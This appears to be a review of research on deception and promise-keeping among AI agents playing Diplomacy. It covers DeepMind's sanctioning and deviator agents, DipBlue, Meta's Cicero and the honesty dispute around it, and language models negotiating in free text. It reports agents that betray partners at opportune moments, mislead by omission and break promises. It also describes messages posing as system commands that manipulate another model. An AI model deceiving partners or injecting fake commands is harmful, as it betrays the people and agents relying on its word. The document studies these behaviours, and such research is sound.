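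The formula helps explain why a lone Sanctioning Agent is weak. If all six other players have betrayed it, no innocent players remain, so S is zero and its score is 2V_F − 1. The orders that maximise this score also maximise V_F. The agent therefore goes back to pursuing its own interest, because it can't hurt all its opponents at once in a game that somebody has to win.

In these experiments, it is also the case that only the betrayed player retaliates. If Germany betrays France, France changes its behaviour, but England keeps making contracts with Germany. The six defenders can form a coalition against a deviator only after it has betrayed each of them. Conditional Deviators soon face such a coalition, because they break a contract for even a slight estimated gain.

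Deviators may often break agreements for no real gain. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes a complete set of orders, so the deviator compares this one option with the best of many alternatives. It scores them using a limited number of simulations, and with enough alternatives, one will often look better by chance. Such mistakes do little harm against Baseline Negotiators, but a Sanctioning Agent punishes the deviator for the rest of the game.

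### The Learned Deviator

A more patient agent might betray its partners only when they can do little to retaliate. Kramár and colleagues tested this with the Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until the position meets two conditions.

- The immediate gain from breaking its contracts, φ, is above a threshold. This gain is the score of its best unrestricted action minus the score of its best action that keeps to the contracts.
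- The danger of retaliation, ψ, is below another threshold.

To calculate ψ, the agent simulates the position after its best unrestricted action and finds the contract partner with the highest chance of winning. It then takes whichever is lower: that partner's chance, or the combined chance of all the players other than the partner and itself. Three invented positions show how this works when Germany is the deviator and France is its strongest partner:

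| Position after the breach | Germany | France | Everyone else | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France is nearly beaten | 50% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Several players are strong | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| France and Germany dominate | 35% | 55% | 10% | 10% |

A nearly beaten France can't do much to punish Germany for breaking an agreement. When France and Germany dominate the board, France is strong but has to stop Germany anyway if it wants to win, so betrayal can't make France much more hostile. Betrayal is riskiest for Germany when France is strong and would otherwise have been fighting another power.

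On the first turn that satisfies both conditions, the agent becomes a Conditional Deviator and remains one for the rest of the game. Kramár and colleagues tried a grid of possible thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. These are the results for the best settings:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
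| Average turn of the deviation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after deviating | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over each Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantages are ratios of win rates, so they are smaller than they may sound. A 1.7% advantage means the deviator wins about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.3% if all seven players were equally good. With 40,000 games, the standard error on such a win rate is just under 0.2 percentage points, about as large as the gain. Picking the best of several settings also tends to exaggerate the advantage. Sanctions removed nearly all the benefit of betrayal, and these figures alone don't firmly establish that any remained.

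This is consistent with the agent winning 53% of the games in which it deviated. The agent waits until its opponents are weak to deviate, so it would probably have won many of those games without breaking a contract. If it deviated in 5% of games, each deviation would need to raise its chance of winning by only about four percentage points to produce the whole advantage.

### Honesty or good timing?

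Kramár and colleagues describe communication in these games as almost entirely truthful, which is a fair description of the messages. For 80 or 90 turns, other players could rely on the Learned Deviator as safely as on a Baseline Negotiator, and both sides benefited from cooperating. If the goal is to make agents' promises useful to each other, sanctioning mostly achieved it.

Keeping 99.8% of contracts is much less reassuring as evidence about the agent's character. Contracts are frequent and usually not worth breaking, so an agent can keep nearly all of them and still commit a serious betrayal. An agent that signed 100 contracts per game and broke one contract in each of three games out of ten would still keep 99.7% of them.

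When France decides whether to trust Germany over Belgium, it needs to know how likely Germany is to keep its word in that particular position, which the average doesn't measure either. A Learned Deviator keeps its word when it has little to gain or much to fear from breaking it, and those cases make up nearly all of its record. Once a position passes both thresholds, it is certain to break its contracts, so if Germany is a Learned Deviator, its excellent reputation would mislead France in those positions.

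An agent that attacks its partner after a one-turn contract expires hasn't breached it, so its record stays perfect. But its refusal to sign again gives the partner some warning, which is presumably why breaking a contract still in force can be worth more.

The Learned Deviator's good behaviour also depends on the opponents used to tune it. If Kramár and colleagues had tuned the thresholds against Baseline Negotiators, the tuning would almost certainly have favoured early and frequent betrayal, since Conditional Deviators did well against them. The agent has no preference for keeping promises in either case. "Well-timed betrayal" therefore seems a better description of its strategy than "honesty", although it treats its partners much as an honest agent would until late in the game.

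Any defence that relies on future punishment is weak against final moves. *Vote-Left* (2026) analyses this problem in The Traitors, a game in which a majority called the Faithful tries to vote out hidden Traitors. It proposes a voting rule under which the players banish anyone who breaks it, but this threat can't deter someone whose vote decides the game before the others can respond. The Learned Deviator first broke a contract with nearly 20 turns left on average, but it had waited until its partners were too weak to respond effectively. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

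### Who keeps punishing?

Sanctioning deters cheating only if agents keep doing it when it hurts them. In the earlier example, France gives up two percentage points to punish Germany, and the other five players benefit. Each of those five would rather have somebody else fight Germany. A Sanctioning Agent that learned from its results could therefore stop sanctioning, especially if many players were breaking contracts.

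A Sanctioning Agent could start breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues examined changes like this and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, meaning that an individual agent could still gain a little by changing its behaviour. They contrast this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players face the same choice again and again and cooperation can be fully stable. A Diplomacy player who has lost most of its units may never be able to punish anyone again.

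This kind of gradual collapse could not occur in the main experiments, because the agents' networks stayed frozen and Kramár and colleagues hard-coded the sanctioning behaviour. The experiments show that sanctions deter deviators when agents reliably impose them, but not that agents trained to win would learn or continue to impose them.

The frozen networks may also make the deviators look less dangerous than they could be. The Learned Deviator had only two adjustable numbers. An agent that could retrain all its networks might learn which contracts leave a partner most exposed, or spend several turns moving its units into position while keeping every promise. These results don't show whether honesty would stay at 99.8% after such training.

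Bachrach and Kramár warn that cooperation could gradually erode, and suggest having the same agents play many games or introducing a system of trust and reputation. A betrayal late in one game would then have consequences in the next. But repetition helps most when the partners stay the same. *When Agents Lie* cites earlier work in which language models' cooperation under repetition deteriorated when the other players varied. Repetition was also less effective than contracts in tests by Tewolde and colleagues.

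A reputation system for Diplomacy would also have to make breaches public. In DeepMind's experiments, England doesn't react to Germany's betrayal of France. If the server published each contract along with the orders, England could check the breach without relying on France's account. More players could then punish the breach, but every player would also learn about the others' alliances, and a joint attack might no longer be a surprise.

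### DipBlue and gradual distrust

DipBlue, an earlier rule-based bot, responds to betrayal by lowering a trust score that it keeps for each opponent. *DipBlue* (2015), by Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, describes how the bot requests peace, alliances and particular orders in the simplest level of the language that Fabregues and Sierra proposed. Each trust score starts at 1. Attacks and broken agreements lower it, and kept agreements or a peaceful border raise it. An attack by a trusted ally lowers it more than the same attack by a known enemy.

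The trust score affects most of DipBlue's decisions. DipBlue is more willing to carry out requests from players it trusts and less willing to attack them. When its trust in a player falls far enough, it ends its peace with that player. The score is a defence against treachery, but it can also lead DipBlue to betray others. It may accept a deal while relations are good and then not carry it out because its trust in the partner has fallen. Sanctioning Agents, by contrast, always honour their own contracts.

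Ferreira and his co-authors tested DipBlue in sets of 70 games, mostly against DumbBot, a simple program that doesn't negotiate. They also built a version called Naive, which makes deals but can't detect when others break them. DipBlue got its best result when it played alongside Naive and five DumbBots. It could betray Naive without consequences, and Naive finished lower than a version of the bot that didn't negotiate. Two DipBlues in the same game did worse than the DipBlue paired with Naive, because each could detect the other's betrayals and former allies often ended up fighting. They still did better than the version without negotiation. *dipblue*, a dissertation on the same bot, likewise reports that betrayal drastically reduced a bot's performance and that keeping track of trust reduced the damage.

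These results agree with DeepMind's on the main point, that an agent which can't react to broken promises may be better off not negotiating. They are much weaker evidence about the value of trust, because DipBlue, unlike Naive, can both detect betrayal and commit it. Its success against Naive shows mainly that betraying a defenceless partner helps the betrayer. Isolating the effect of the defence would require pairing a betrayer with a bot that detects broken agreements but never breaks any.

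Trust scores didn't help when there was nobody to negotiate with. Against six DumbBots, DipBlue's average finishing place was 4.63, compared with 4.3 for the version without trust or negotiation (lower is better). Ferreira and colleagues suggest that attacks by neighbours made DipBlue too aggressive towards them. The difference may also be due to chance. If all seven places are equally likely, the average over 70 games has a standard error of about 0.24, and the gap between the two bots is only 0.33. Win rates also varied with the power a bot played, from 0.4% with the worst to 44.5% with the best.

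An advantage of DipBlue's gradual approach is that trust can recover. DeepMind's agents retaliate permanently, which is workable because their contracts list exactly which orders are allowed, so they never mistake a kept promise for a broken one. Agents that make agreements in ordinary conversation don't have that certainty. If such an agent retaliated permanently and wrongly detected a breach in 1% of its agreements, there would be a 63% chance that it would start retaliating against an entirely honest partner within 100 agreements.

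## Free conversation between people and with Cicero

People who negotiate in ordinary language often fail to see a betrayal coming, even from a partner who has helped them for several seasons. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 249 games from two online platforms, containing 145,000 messages, to look for warning signs that the victims had missed.

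### Signs of a coming betrayal

The researchers identified friendships and betrayals from the players' orders. Two players counted as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other over at least three seasons. A friendship counted as ending in betrayal if it ended in at least two hostile acts, such as invading the other player's territory or supporting an enemy. For comparison, they matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with one that never did, of similar length and from a similar stage of the game.

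Before a betrayal, the future betrayer tended to write more positively than the victim, while the victim wrote more about future plans, using words such as "next" and "thereafter". The lasting friendships showed no such imbalance. As the betrayal approached, betrayers became even more positive but less polite. Their victims became more polite and made more requests.

These differences are too small to give much warning. A statistical model based on them could distinguish seasons that led to betrayal from seasons in lasting friendships with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common kind. Niculae and colleagues point out that the model did better than the victims, who noticed nothing. But the comparison is unfair to the players, because the dataset includes only cases in which the victim was still helping the betrayer. Players who foresaw an attack would usually have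 stopped helping, so their cases would be missing.

### Players who label their own lies

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had senders mark whether each message was a lie and recipients mark whether they believed it. The senders' labels are better evidence of what players intended than their orders alone. The 84 players wrote 17,289 messages over 12 games, each lasting more than a month.

About 4.5% of the messages were lies, or about 65 per game and nine per player, according to *PU-Lie* (2025), a later study of the same data. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted these lies by subject and found that deceptive statements about moves make up less than 1.7% of all messages. Most lies must therefore be about something else. In one example, Italy assures another player that they are friends and that all its messages have been truthful, a kind of lie that nobody can check against the orders.

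### How Cicero writes a message

Meta's Cicero was the first agent to play at a human level in games with free conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a language model writes the messages and a separate planner chooses the moves. The planner works much like the search in Diplodocus, Meta's no-press agent. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it further on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games.

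To write to another player, Cicero does the following:

1. A model trained on human games takes in the board and Cicero's conversations, and predicts the orders each player is likely to give.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions by giving more weight to orders that would benefit the player concerned. It then chooses one set of orders for Cicero.
3. The planner also chooses a set of orders for the recipient. From those the recipient might plausibly give, it takes the set that is best for Cicero.
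4. The language model receives both sets of orders, which Meta calls the "intent", and writes a message that fits them.
5. Filters reject messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would harm Cicero's position.

Cicero recalculates the intent every time it sends or receives a message. At the deadline, it submits the orders from its latest plan.

Cicero writes free-form text, but its plan for the current turn partly determines what it writes. Suppose Cicero plays Germany in the Belgium position and plans to support a French attack. The language model receives the German support order and the French attack, and might write, "If you go for Belgium, I'll support you from the Ruhr." If Cicero plans to march into Burgundy instead, the model receives that order and is much less likely to make the same offer.

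Meta used human games, in which people lie, to teach Cicero's language model how messages relate to orders. If Meta had labelled each message with the orders its sender went on to give, the model would have learned from false offers of support to offer support while planning an attack. So Meta trained another model to infer which orders each message implied, and used those orders as labels.

To keep lies from confusing this labelling model, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*) calculated how likely each turn in the data was to be followed by the other player opening the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They then removed the 5% of turns where a complaint was most likely. In a test on 194 messages, the predicted orders included the ones mentioned in the message 97% of the time, up from 93% without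 this step.

Expert players judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but not the intent.

In the league games, 16 classifiers that filter out nonsense then rejected 53% of the messages the model wrote, and a check against the intent rejected 19%. The intent check rejects a message if it estimates that the message would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely.

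In a test on 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 contradicted the intent. The check caught 13 of these (65%) and also rejected 24% of the other messages. If the final version made mistakes at the same rate, roughly 1% of the messages that passed the check would contradict the intent. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, so this would be about one message per game.

### What the plan doesn't control

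The intent covers only the orders of two players, so it doesn't constrain what Cicero says about anything else. For example, Cicero could tell France the truth about the German army in the Ruhr but give a false account of its talks with England. The language model also tended to invent details about a personal life and earlier games. To reduce this, Meta blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game".

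Cicero's promises about later turns are even less connected to its planning. To save time, Cicero plans only the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the later orders in the intent. If Cicero promises in the Spring to stay out of Burgundy in the Fall, the promise reflects what a person might do next, because Cicero hasn't planned its Fall orders yet.

Cicero can also mislead by leaving things out. If its intent contains an attack on the recipient, the language model could announce the attack. To prevent this, Cicero generates eight candidate messages and estimates how each would change the recipient's orders. If the choice matters enough, it rejects the three messages with the worst results for itself. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* observes that Cicero can also avoid writing to a player, or talk about other parts of its plan.

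When Cicero chooses its final orders, a promise counts for something, but not much. It picks the action a that maximises

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is its expected score, τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. Suppose Germany has promised to support France, and τ is 80% for the support and 5% for the march into Burgundy. The promise then gives support an advantage of 0.003 × ln(0.80/0.05), or about 0.008. Cicero would break its word for any gain of more than 0.8 percentage points in expected score, where the average player scores 14.3%. DeepMind's contracts would forbid the march altogether.

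Cicero's messages could also be inconsistent in fast games, where Meta used a separate machine for each of its six conversations. The machines worked independently, so France and England could receive offers based on slightly different plans, even if each offer fitted the plan behind it.

### Results in the online league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and the 82 human opponents didn't know that a program was taking part. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

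A strong planner could have produced much of this score without good conversation. Brown and colleagues estimated how much the messages contributed by counting supports for moves that the other player actually made. They compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anybody had spoken, and with the orders Diplodocus would have given in the same positions.

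| Orders | Matching supports per game, given or received |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus, which ignores conversation | 1.6 |
| Cicero before the turn's messages | 2.1 |
| Cicero after the turn's messages | 2.6 |
| Human players | 3.5 |

Talking increased these matching supports by about a quarter, which shows that Cicero used the conversations to fit its orders to its partners'. People still coordinated better than Cicero did. The figures don't measure what would have happened in a silent game, because the other players had already talked to Cicero when they chose their orders.

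### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that the planner made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, and Meta's website presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero "does not intentionally lie", though it may change its mind after discussing a plan. Andrew Goff, the world champion who had reviewed SearchBot's games, added that Cicero only "lied" by accident. He said it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

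Peter Park, an MIT researcher, and his co-authors disagreed. According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, their 2023 survey of AI deception reported several cases from Cicero's games that Meta's article hadn't flagged. The NY Post's *Meta’s AI system ‘Cicero’ learning how to lie, deceive humans* quotes Park as saying Cicero had become "a master of deception".

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. Suppose Cicero, as Germany, offers France support and plans to give it. Two minutes later England makes a better offer, and the planner switches to the march into Burgundy. Meta can fairly say that the promise matched the plan when Cicero sent it. But France still believes the promise, and nothing in the design requires Cicero to correct it. The filters might even block a correction, since it would help France defend Burgundy.

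Cicero then profits from a false belief that it created. The original offer wasn't a lie, but this is still deception in the broader sense used earlier for Diplodocus's pointless supports. "By accident" is also a generous description, because Meta built Cicero to reconsider its plan after every message and to filter out messages that would hurt its position. Promises broken without warning are a predictable result of that design.

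Some of Meta's other claims go further than the design supports. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". That can't be true of statements about other players, or of promises about later turns, because Cicero has no plan for those turns. The check that compares messages with Cicero's intent also missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's own test.

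A log of Cicero's intents, the kind of record DARPA wanted for studying deception, would help researchers identify which of its broken promises were false when it made them. They couldn't use the log to decide whether an agent should warn a partner when its plan changes.

### Cicero against people who knew about it

Wongkamjan and colleagues compared Cicero's honesty with people's in 24 new games. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. The participants knew that a program was playing, but not which powers it controlled. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and most games ended after 14 rounds of movement.

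Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 player places, so it would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good. It averaged more supply centres than the human players did with each of the seven powers. The difference was small for Italy (4.1 to 3.9) and large for Austria (7.9 to 1.0).

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating, and took Cicero's planned orders from its stored intents. If Germany suggests an attack on Belgium, and France adds that attack to its orders after the conversation, this counts as persuasion. To measure broken commitments, they used the program described earlier, which looks for promised moves that the sender didn't make.

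| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Success rate of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The difference in persuasion is large, and the program measured it fairly accurately. People and Cicero tried to persuade others equally often, in about 8% of their messages. Cicero's low success rate may be partly due to how it chooses suggestions, since it proposes only orders that the recipient was fairly likely to give anyway.

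The evidence on deception is weaker. About half of the program's detections were false alarms. The rates are also per message, and Cicero writes about twice as much as a person does. Extra honest messages lower the rate without reducing the harm to a partner who loses a supply centre to a broken promise. Counted per player, the program detected 1.3 broken commitments per game for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

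People also labelled their own lies, marking 273 messages to Cicero and 45 messages to other people. Together these were 4.3% of everything they wrote, close to the rate in the games that Peskov and colleagues collected. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to people. This exaggerates the difference, because people wrote to Cicero more often than to each other. Lies made up about 5.3% of the messages people sent to Cicero and about 2.0% of those they sent to each other.

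Recipients suspected 14.4% of the messages from Cicero and 7.1% of those from other people, but they were very bad at recognising lies. Of the 162 messages from people that they marked as lies, only five (3%) were lies, compared with the 2% expected from picking messages at random. Their distrust of Cicero is therefore poor evidence that it lied more than people did.

Meta's defence of Cicero was that it meant its promises and later changed its plan, and much of the human behaviour fits that description too. In a sample of 1,611 messages written by people, experts judged 16 to be deceptive, but the senders had labelled only three of those as lies. In one exchange, Germany asks France whether they can both stay out of Burgundy. France agrees, labels the answer as true, and then moves to Burgundy. Some players may have mislabelled their messages, but many probably decided to break their word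 only after giving it.

The overlap was just as small in the other direction. The senders in this sample labelled 75 messages as lies, and the outside experts disagreed with 72 of those labels. A researcher who only compares promises with moves will therefore miss most of what players regard as lying.

### Restricting what Cicero may say

Wongkamjan and colleagues also varied Cicero's messages while keeping its planner the same. This is the closest thing to a direct test of what the negotiation channel is worth. They ran 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers. Three randomly chosen powers could send messages, and the other four played in silence. The three all had the same kind of channel, with 60 games for each kind:

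- **Full language:** Cicero could send its normal messages.
- **Moves only:** a program blocked every message in which it found no game action.
- **Random messages:** Cicero sent messages from old human games, matched by sender, recipient and year but not by position.

The moves-only channel resembles the lower levels of DAIDE, although the messages were still in English.

The researchers then estimated how the power played and the channel type affected the final supply centre count. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The best channel, moves only, yielded just 0.2 centres more than random messages, and none of the differences between channels was statistically significant. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an article from a partner university, takes this as a sign that negotiation contributes little to Cicero's success.

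That conclusion is too strong for games with people, since every player in this experiment was a copy of Cicero. In each game, a power with a channel could talk to only two others. The estimates are also quite uncertain: the 95% interval for moves-only messages runs from a loss of 0.5 centres to a gain of 0.9, and the average player has just under five. The researchers planned to repeat the test with people in five to ten games, but even ten games could detect only a very large change in how often Cicero wins.

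Meta's own tests, which Brown and colleagues report, gave a different result. In each game, one altered Cicero played against six identical opponents, usually for 280 games per combination. In some combinations, the opponents were "imitation agents", which copy human moves and messages without planning.

| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six normal Ciceros |
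|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Writes without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |

Cicero's score against imitation agents fell by more than half when it sent no messages. However, Brown and colleagues warn that these opponents react more to the number of messages than to their content. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages also tend to cooperate, so the imitation agents treat frequent messages as a sign of friendship, which Cicero could exploit just by writing more.

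The results against normal Ciceros are more informative, because writing more messages gained little in those games. A Cicero that neither sent nor used messages scored 10.5%, about a quarter less than normal. It was the only player left out of the conversation, like the lone silent agent among DeepMind's negotiators. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran games in which four of the seven players were silent, so the three that could talk had fewer chances to ally against them. This may explain why only Meta found a clear effect.

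Removing the intents and filters, which tied Cicero's messages to its plan, made no measurable difference against other Ciceros and didn't hurt its performance against imitation agents. Matching messages to plans could matter more with people, because they notice contradictions and remember broken promises.

Neither team reported how often Cicero broke its promises under each restriction. The tests measure how the restrictions affect playing strength, not whether Cicero would deceive its partners less if it were limited to messages about moves.

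### Detecting deceptive offers

A player who can't restrict a partner's messages can try to judge which ones to believe. Cicero predicts which orders the sender is likely to give after the conversation, rather than labeling each message true or false. It then assigns a promised order a lower probability if the sender would do better with another one.

Cicero's planner protects it from a trick that works on agents trained only to imitate people. In one position, an imitation model playing England gave a 94% probability to moving an army by sea to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The model's probability of going to Belgium rose to 85%. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model treated the message as evidence of one. Cicero's planner rejects the move to Belgium if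 it would be bad for England.

*Should I Trust You?* trains a detector specifically for deceptive offers, using counterfactual reinforcement learning, which makes comparisons with what would happen if a player acted differently. Experts had written out the proposed deals in only 344 of the training messages, and 59 of those were lies. The researchers added 1,500 messages that a program had interpreted, and tested the detector on 1,000 others, 80 of which were lies.

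Even a good lie detector is hard to use because lies are rare. If a detector caught 70% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of honest messages, 55% of its alarms would be correct when 8% of messages are lies, as in that test set. At the 4.5% rate for all the games, 40% would be correct. If it looked only for false statements about moves, which make up at most 1.7% of messages, fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

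Unreliable labels add to the difficulty. *PU-Lie* treats messages without a lie label as a mixture of truths and undetected lies. That seems sensible, because people failed to label many deceptive messages in the games with Cicero.

Language models can also produce convincing explanations for weak accusations. In an example from *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), France tells England that Germany wanted France to attack England. The model labels this a lie, with the explanation that France was the one who wanted to attack. But England has just replied that Germany had also been pressing it to deal with France first, which fits France's story. Only France and Germany know what Germany said, and Germany could lie if England asked.

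## Language models negotiating in free text

Cicero learned from millions of human messages and used a separate planner to choose its moves. A general-purpose language model can play Diplomacy without that training or a planner if it is given a written description of the board. The model then writes both the messages and the orders, and no other program checks that they agree.

### From the board to a set of orders

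Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets almost any language model play with private messages and no special training. Each turn has four steps:

1. The software describes the position as text. For each unit it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units, the nearest supply centres the player doesn't own and the possible moves. It adds recent orders, the player's goals, a private diary and the player's rating of every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.
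2. The models exchange messages, usually for three rounds. In each round they all write at the same time, to one power or to everybody.
3. Each model writes a private summary of the talks, including the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them.
4. Each model explains its reasoning and submits its orders. If it answers too late or gets an order wrong, the software tries again and eventually makes the unit hold.

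Suppose a model playing Germany offers to support the French attack on Belgium. To keep its word, it has to write "A RUH S A PIC - BEL" in the fourth step. The prompt lists the moves open to Germany's own units but not the supports they could give to other powers, so the model has to work out that order from the map. It could break its promise on purpose or by writing the order incorrectly.

The private summary resembles the log of intentions that would help researchers tell a lie from a change of mind, but the model writes it after the talks, so it doesn't show what the model planned when it made the offer. The older set-up in *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) is better in this respect because every reply contains the model's private reasoning, then the orders it currently intends to give, and then its messages.

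In one game under the ordinary rules, GPT-4 played both Austria and Russia. Russia asked for a demilitarised zone in Galicia, where Austria had an army. Austria replied that it was moving this army to Ukraine, a Russian province, and that this would leave Galicia demilitarised. Although it told the truth about that move, its claim about Galicia was a lie, as it also planned to send a second army there from Vienna on the same turn.

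### How well the models play

Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The games ran until 1925 at the latest. The score was

last year survived + supply centres + years left over after a win.

The published results imply that the scoring counts years from 1900. France would get 31 points (25 + 6) for surviving to 1925 with six centres, and 53 points (25 + 18 + 10) for winning with 18 centres in 1915.

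The average scores of 12 models ranged from 29.4 for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for OpenAI's o3. The lowest score is about what France would get for surviving with four or five centres, having started with three. The top six models scored between 38.1 and 41.2, with margins of error of about three points, so their exact order means little. Models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, generally scored higher (correlation 0.65). All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models are much stronger.

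The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Weaker models tended to leave their units where they were. Duffy and colleagues tried increasingly aggressive prompts, the last of which described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Hold orders fell from 59% to 24% of all orders from Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the most aggressive one. A low score with a plain prompt may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model could play.

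### Broken promises

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four models made as France, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in the messages and sorted them into four types. A second copy compared them with the orders France gave on the same turn. These are the shares of promises that it judged broken:

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To give support |
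|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, the rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Duffy and colleagues think the models have learned something about the strategic downsides of promises, because the models keep the promises that are easy to keep and break the ones that would limit them most.

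A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to carry out than others. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, and many of the weaker models gave hold orders more than half the time. To support another power, a model has to write an order that the prompt doesn't list and that exactly matches that power's move. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it didn't distinguish a botched support order from a betrayal.

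The first judge's instructions also covered phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should...", so a player could appear to have broken its word when it had only made a suggestion. For example, France might suggest a joint attack on Belgium and sensibly call it off after Germany refuses. When Duffy and colleagues ran the judge several times on 50 messages, its answers matched 84% of the time, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

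The first two columns are better evidence of bad faith, because a model is less likely to attack somebody by mistake than to get a support order wrong. They also account for most of the gap between the best and worst models. Kimi-K2 makes more promises to attack than Gemini does, but if it made the same mix of promises as Gemini, its overall rate would fall only from 51% to 48%.

The prompts told every model to "expand aggressively", so these rates don't measure how models behave without that instruction. Still, models also broke promises in the one-move games of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, where they had little room to do so by mistake. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that, in a game about sharing natural resources, 44% of agents' announcements didn't match their next moves, even though the agents had no permission to lie. With permission, the figure was 65%.

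The tracking method can also miss betrayals. In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In Fall 1906, France demanded that Italy pull back two armies and offered in return to redirect a French army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied. In Spring 1908, France used the army in Tuscany to invade Italy. Since the judge compared promises only with the orders that immediately followed, it wouldn't have counted this attack against the 1906 offer.

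Kimi-K2 behaved very differently when it played Turkey against o3's Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, and Turkey agreed although it could have defended itself. Russia then went after Ankara as well. Turkey kept asking for cooperation and, when it was about to lose its last unit, passed on intelligence about Italy. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and gives in to stronger ones. Two selected games can't establish that, especially since Kimi-K2 played a different power in each.

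### Persuading another model

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion by replaying one position many times. Mistral-Small played the other powers, all of which rated Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one negotiating phase to change this. In different versions, it was instructed to use reason, apologise sincerely, lie, appeal to empathy, appeal to fairness, or send a message posing as a system command. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

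Lies and apologies worked much better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness. The AAAI version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2026) adds that those last three approaches had no effect distinguishable from zero. The false commands succeeded about as often as the best of the other approaches but improved the ratings more than twice as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive models. GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing without the false commands.

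These commands have no equivalent among human players. They work because a language model receives both its instructions and its opponents' messages as text and may confuse the two. The results may be specific to Mistral-Small, since it was the only target. The experiment also measured only the ratings, so France might start calling Turkey neutral and still order the same attack.

### Tactics that go with success

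An agent that negotiates in free text can flatter, apologise and joke as well as propose moves. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied whether this freedom is useful. They looked for eight tactics in players' messages from 4,000 games between people on webDiplomacy.

Li and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label the messages, giving it written instructions and eight examples. They compared its labels with those of three experts on 128 messages. The model agreed with the experts moderately well, and better than crowd workers did. It recognised apologies and compliments easily but had trouble with personal thoughts.

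For each tactic, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between using it and gaining supply centres in the same year:

| Tactic | What the player writes about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Plans and goals for moves | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Trust and mutual understanding | 0.20 |
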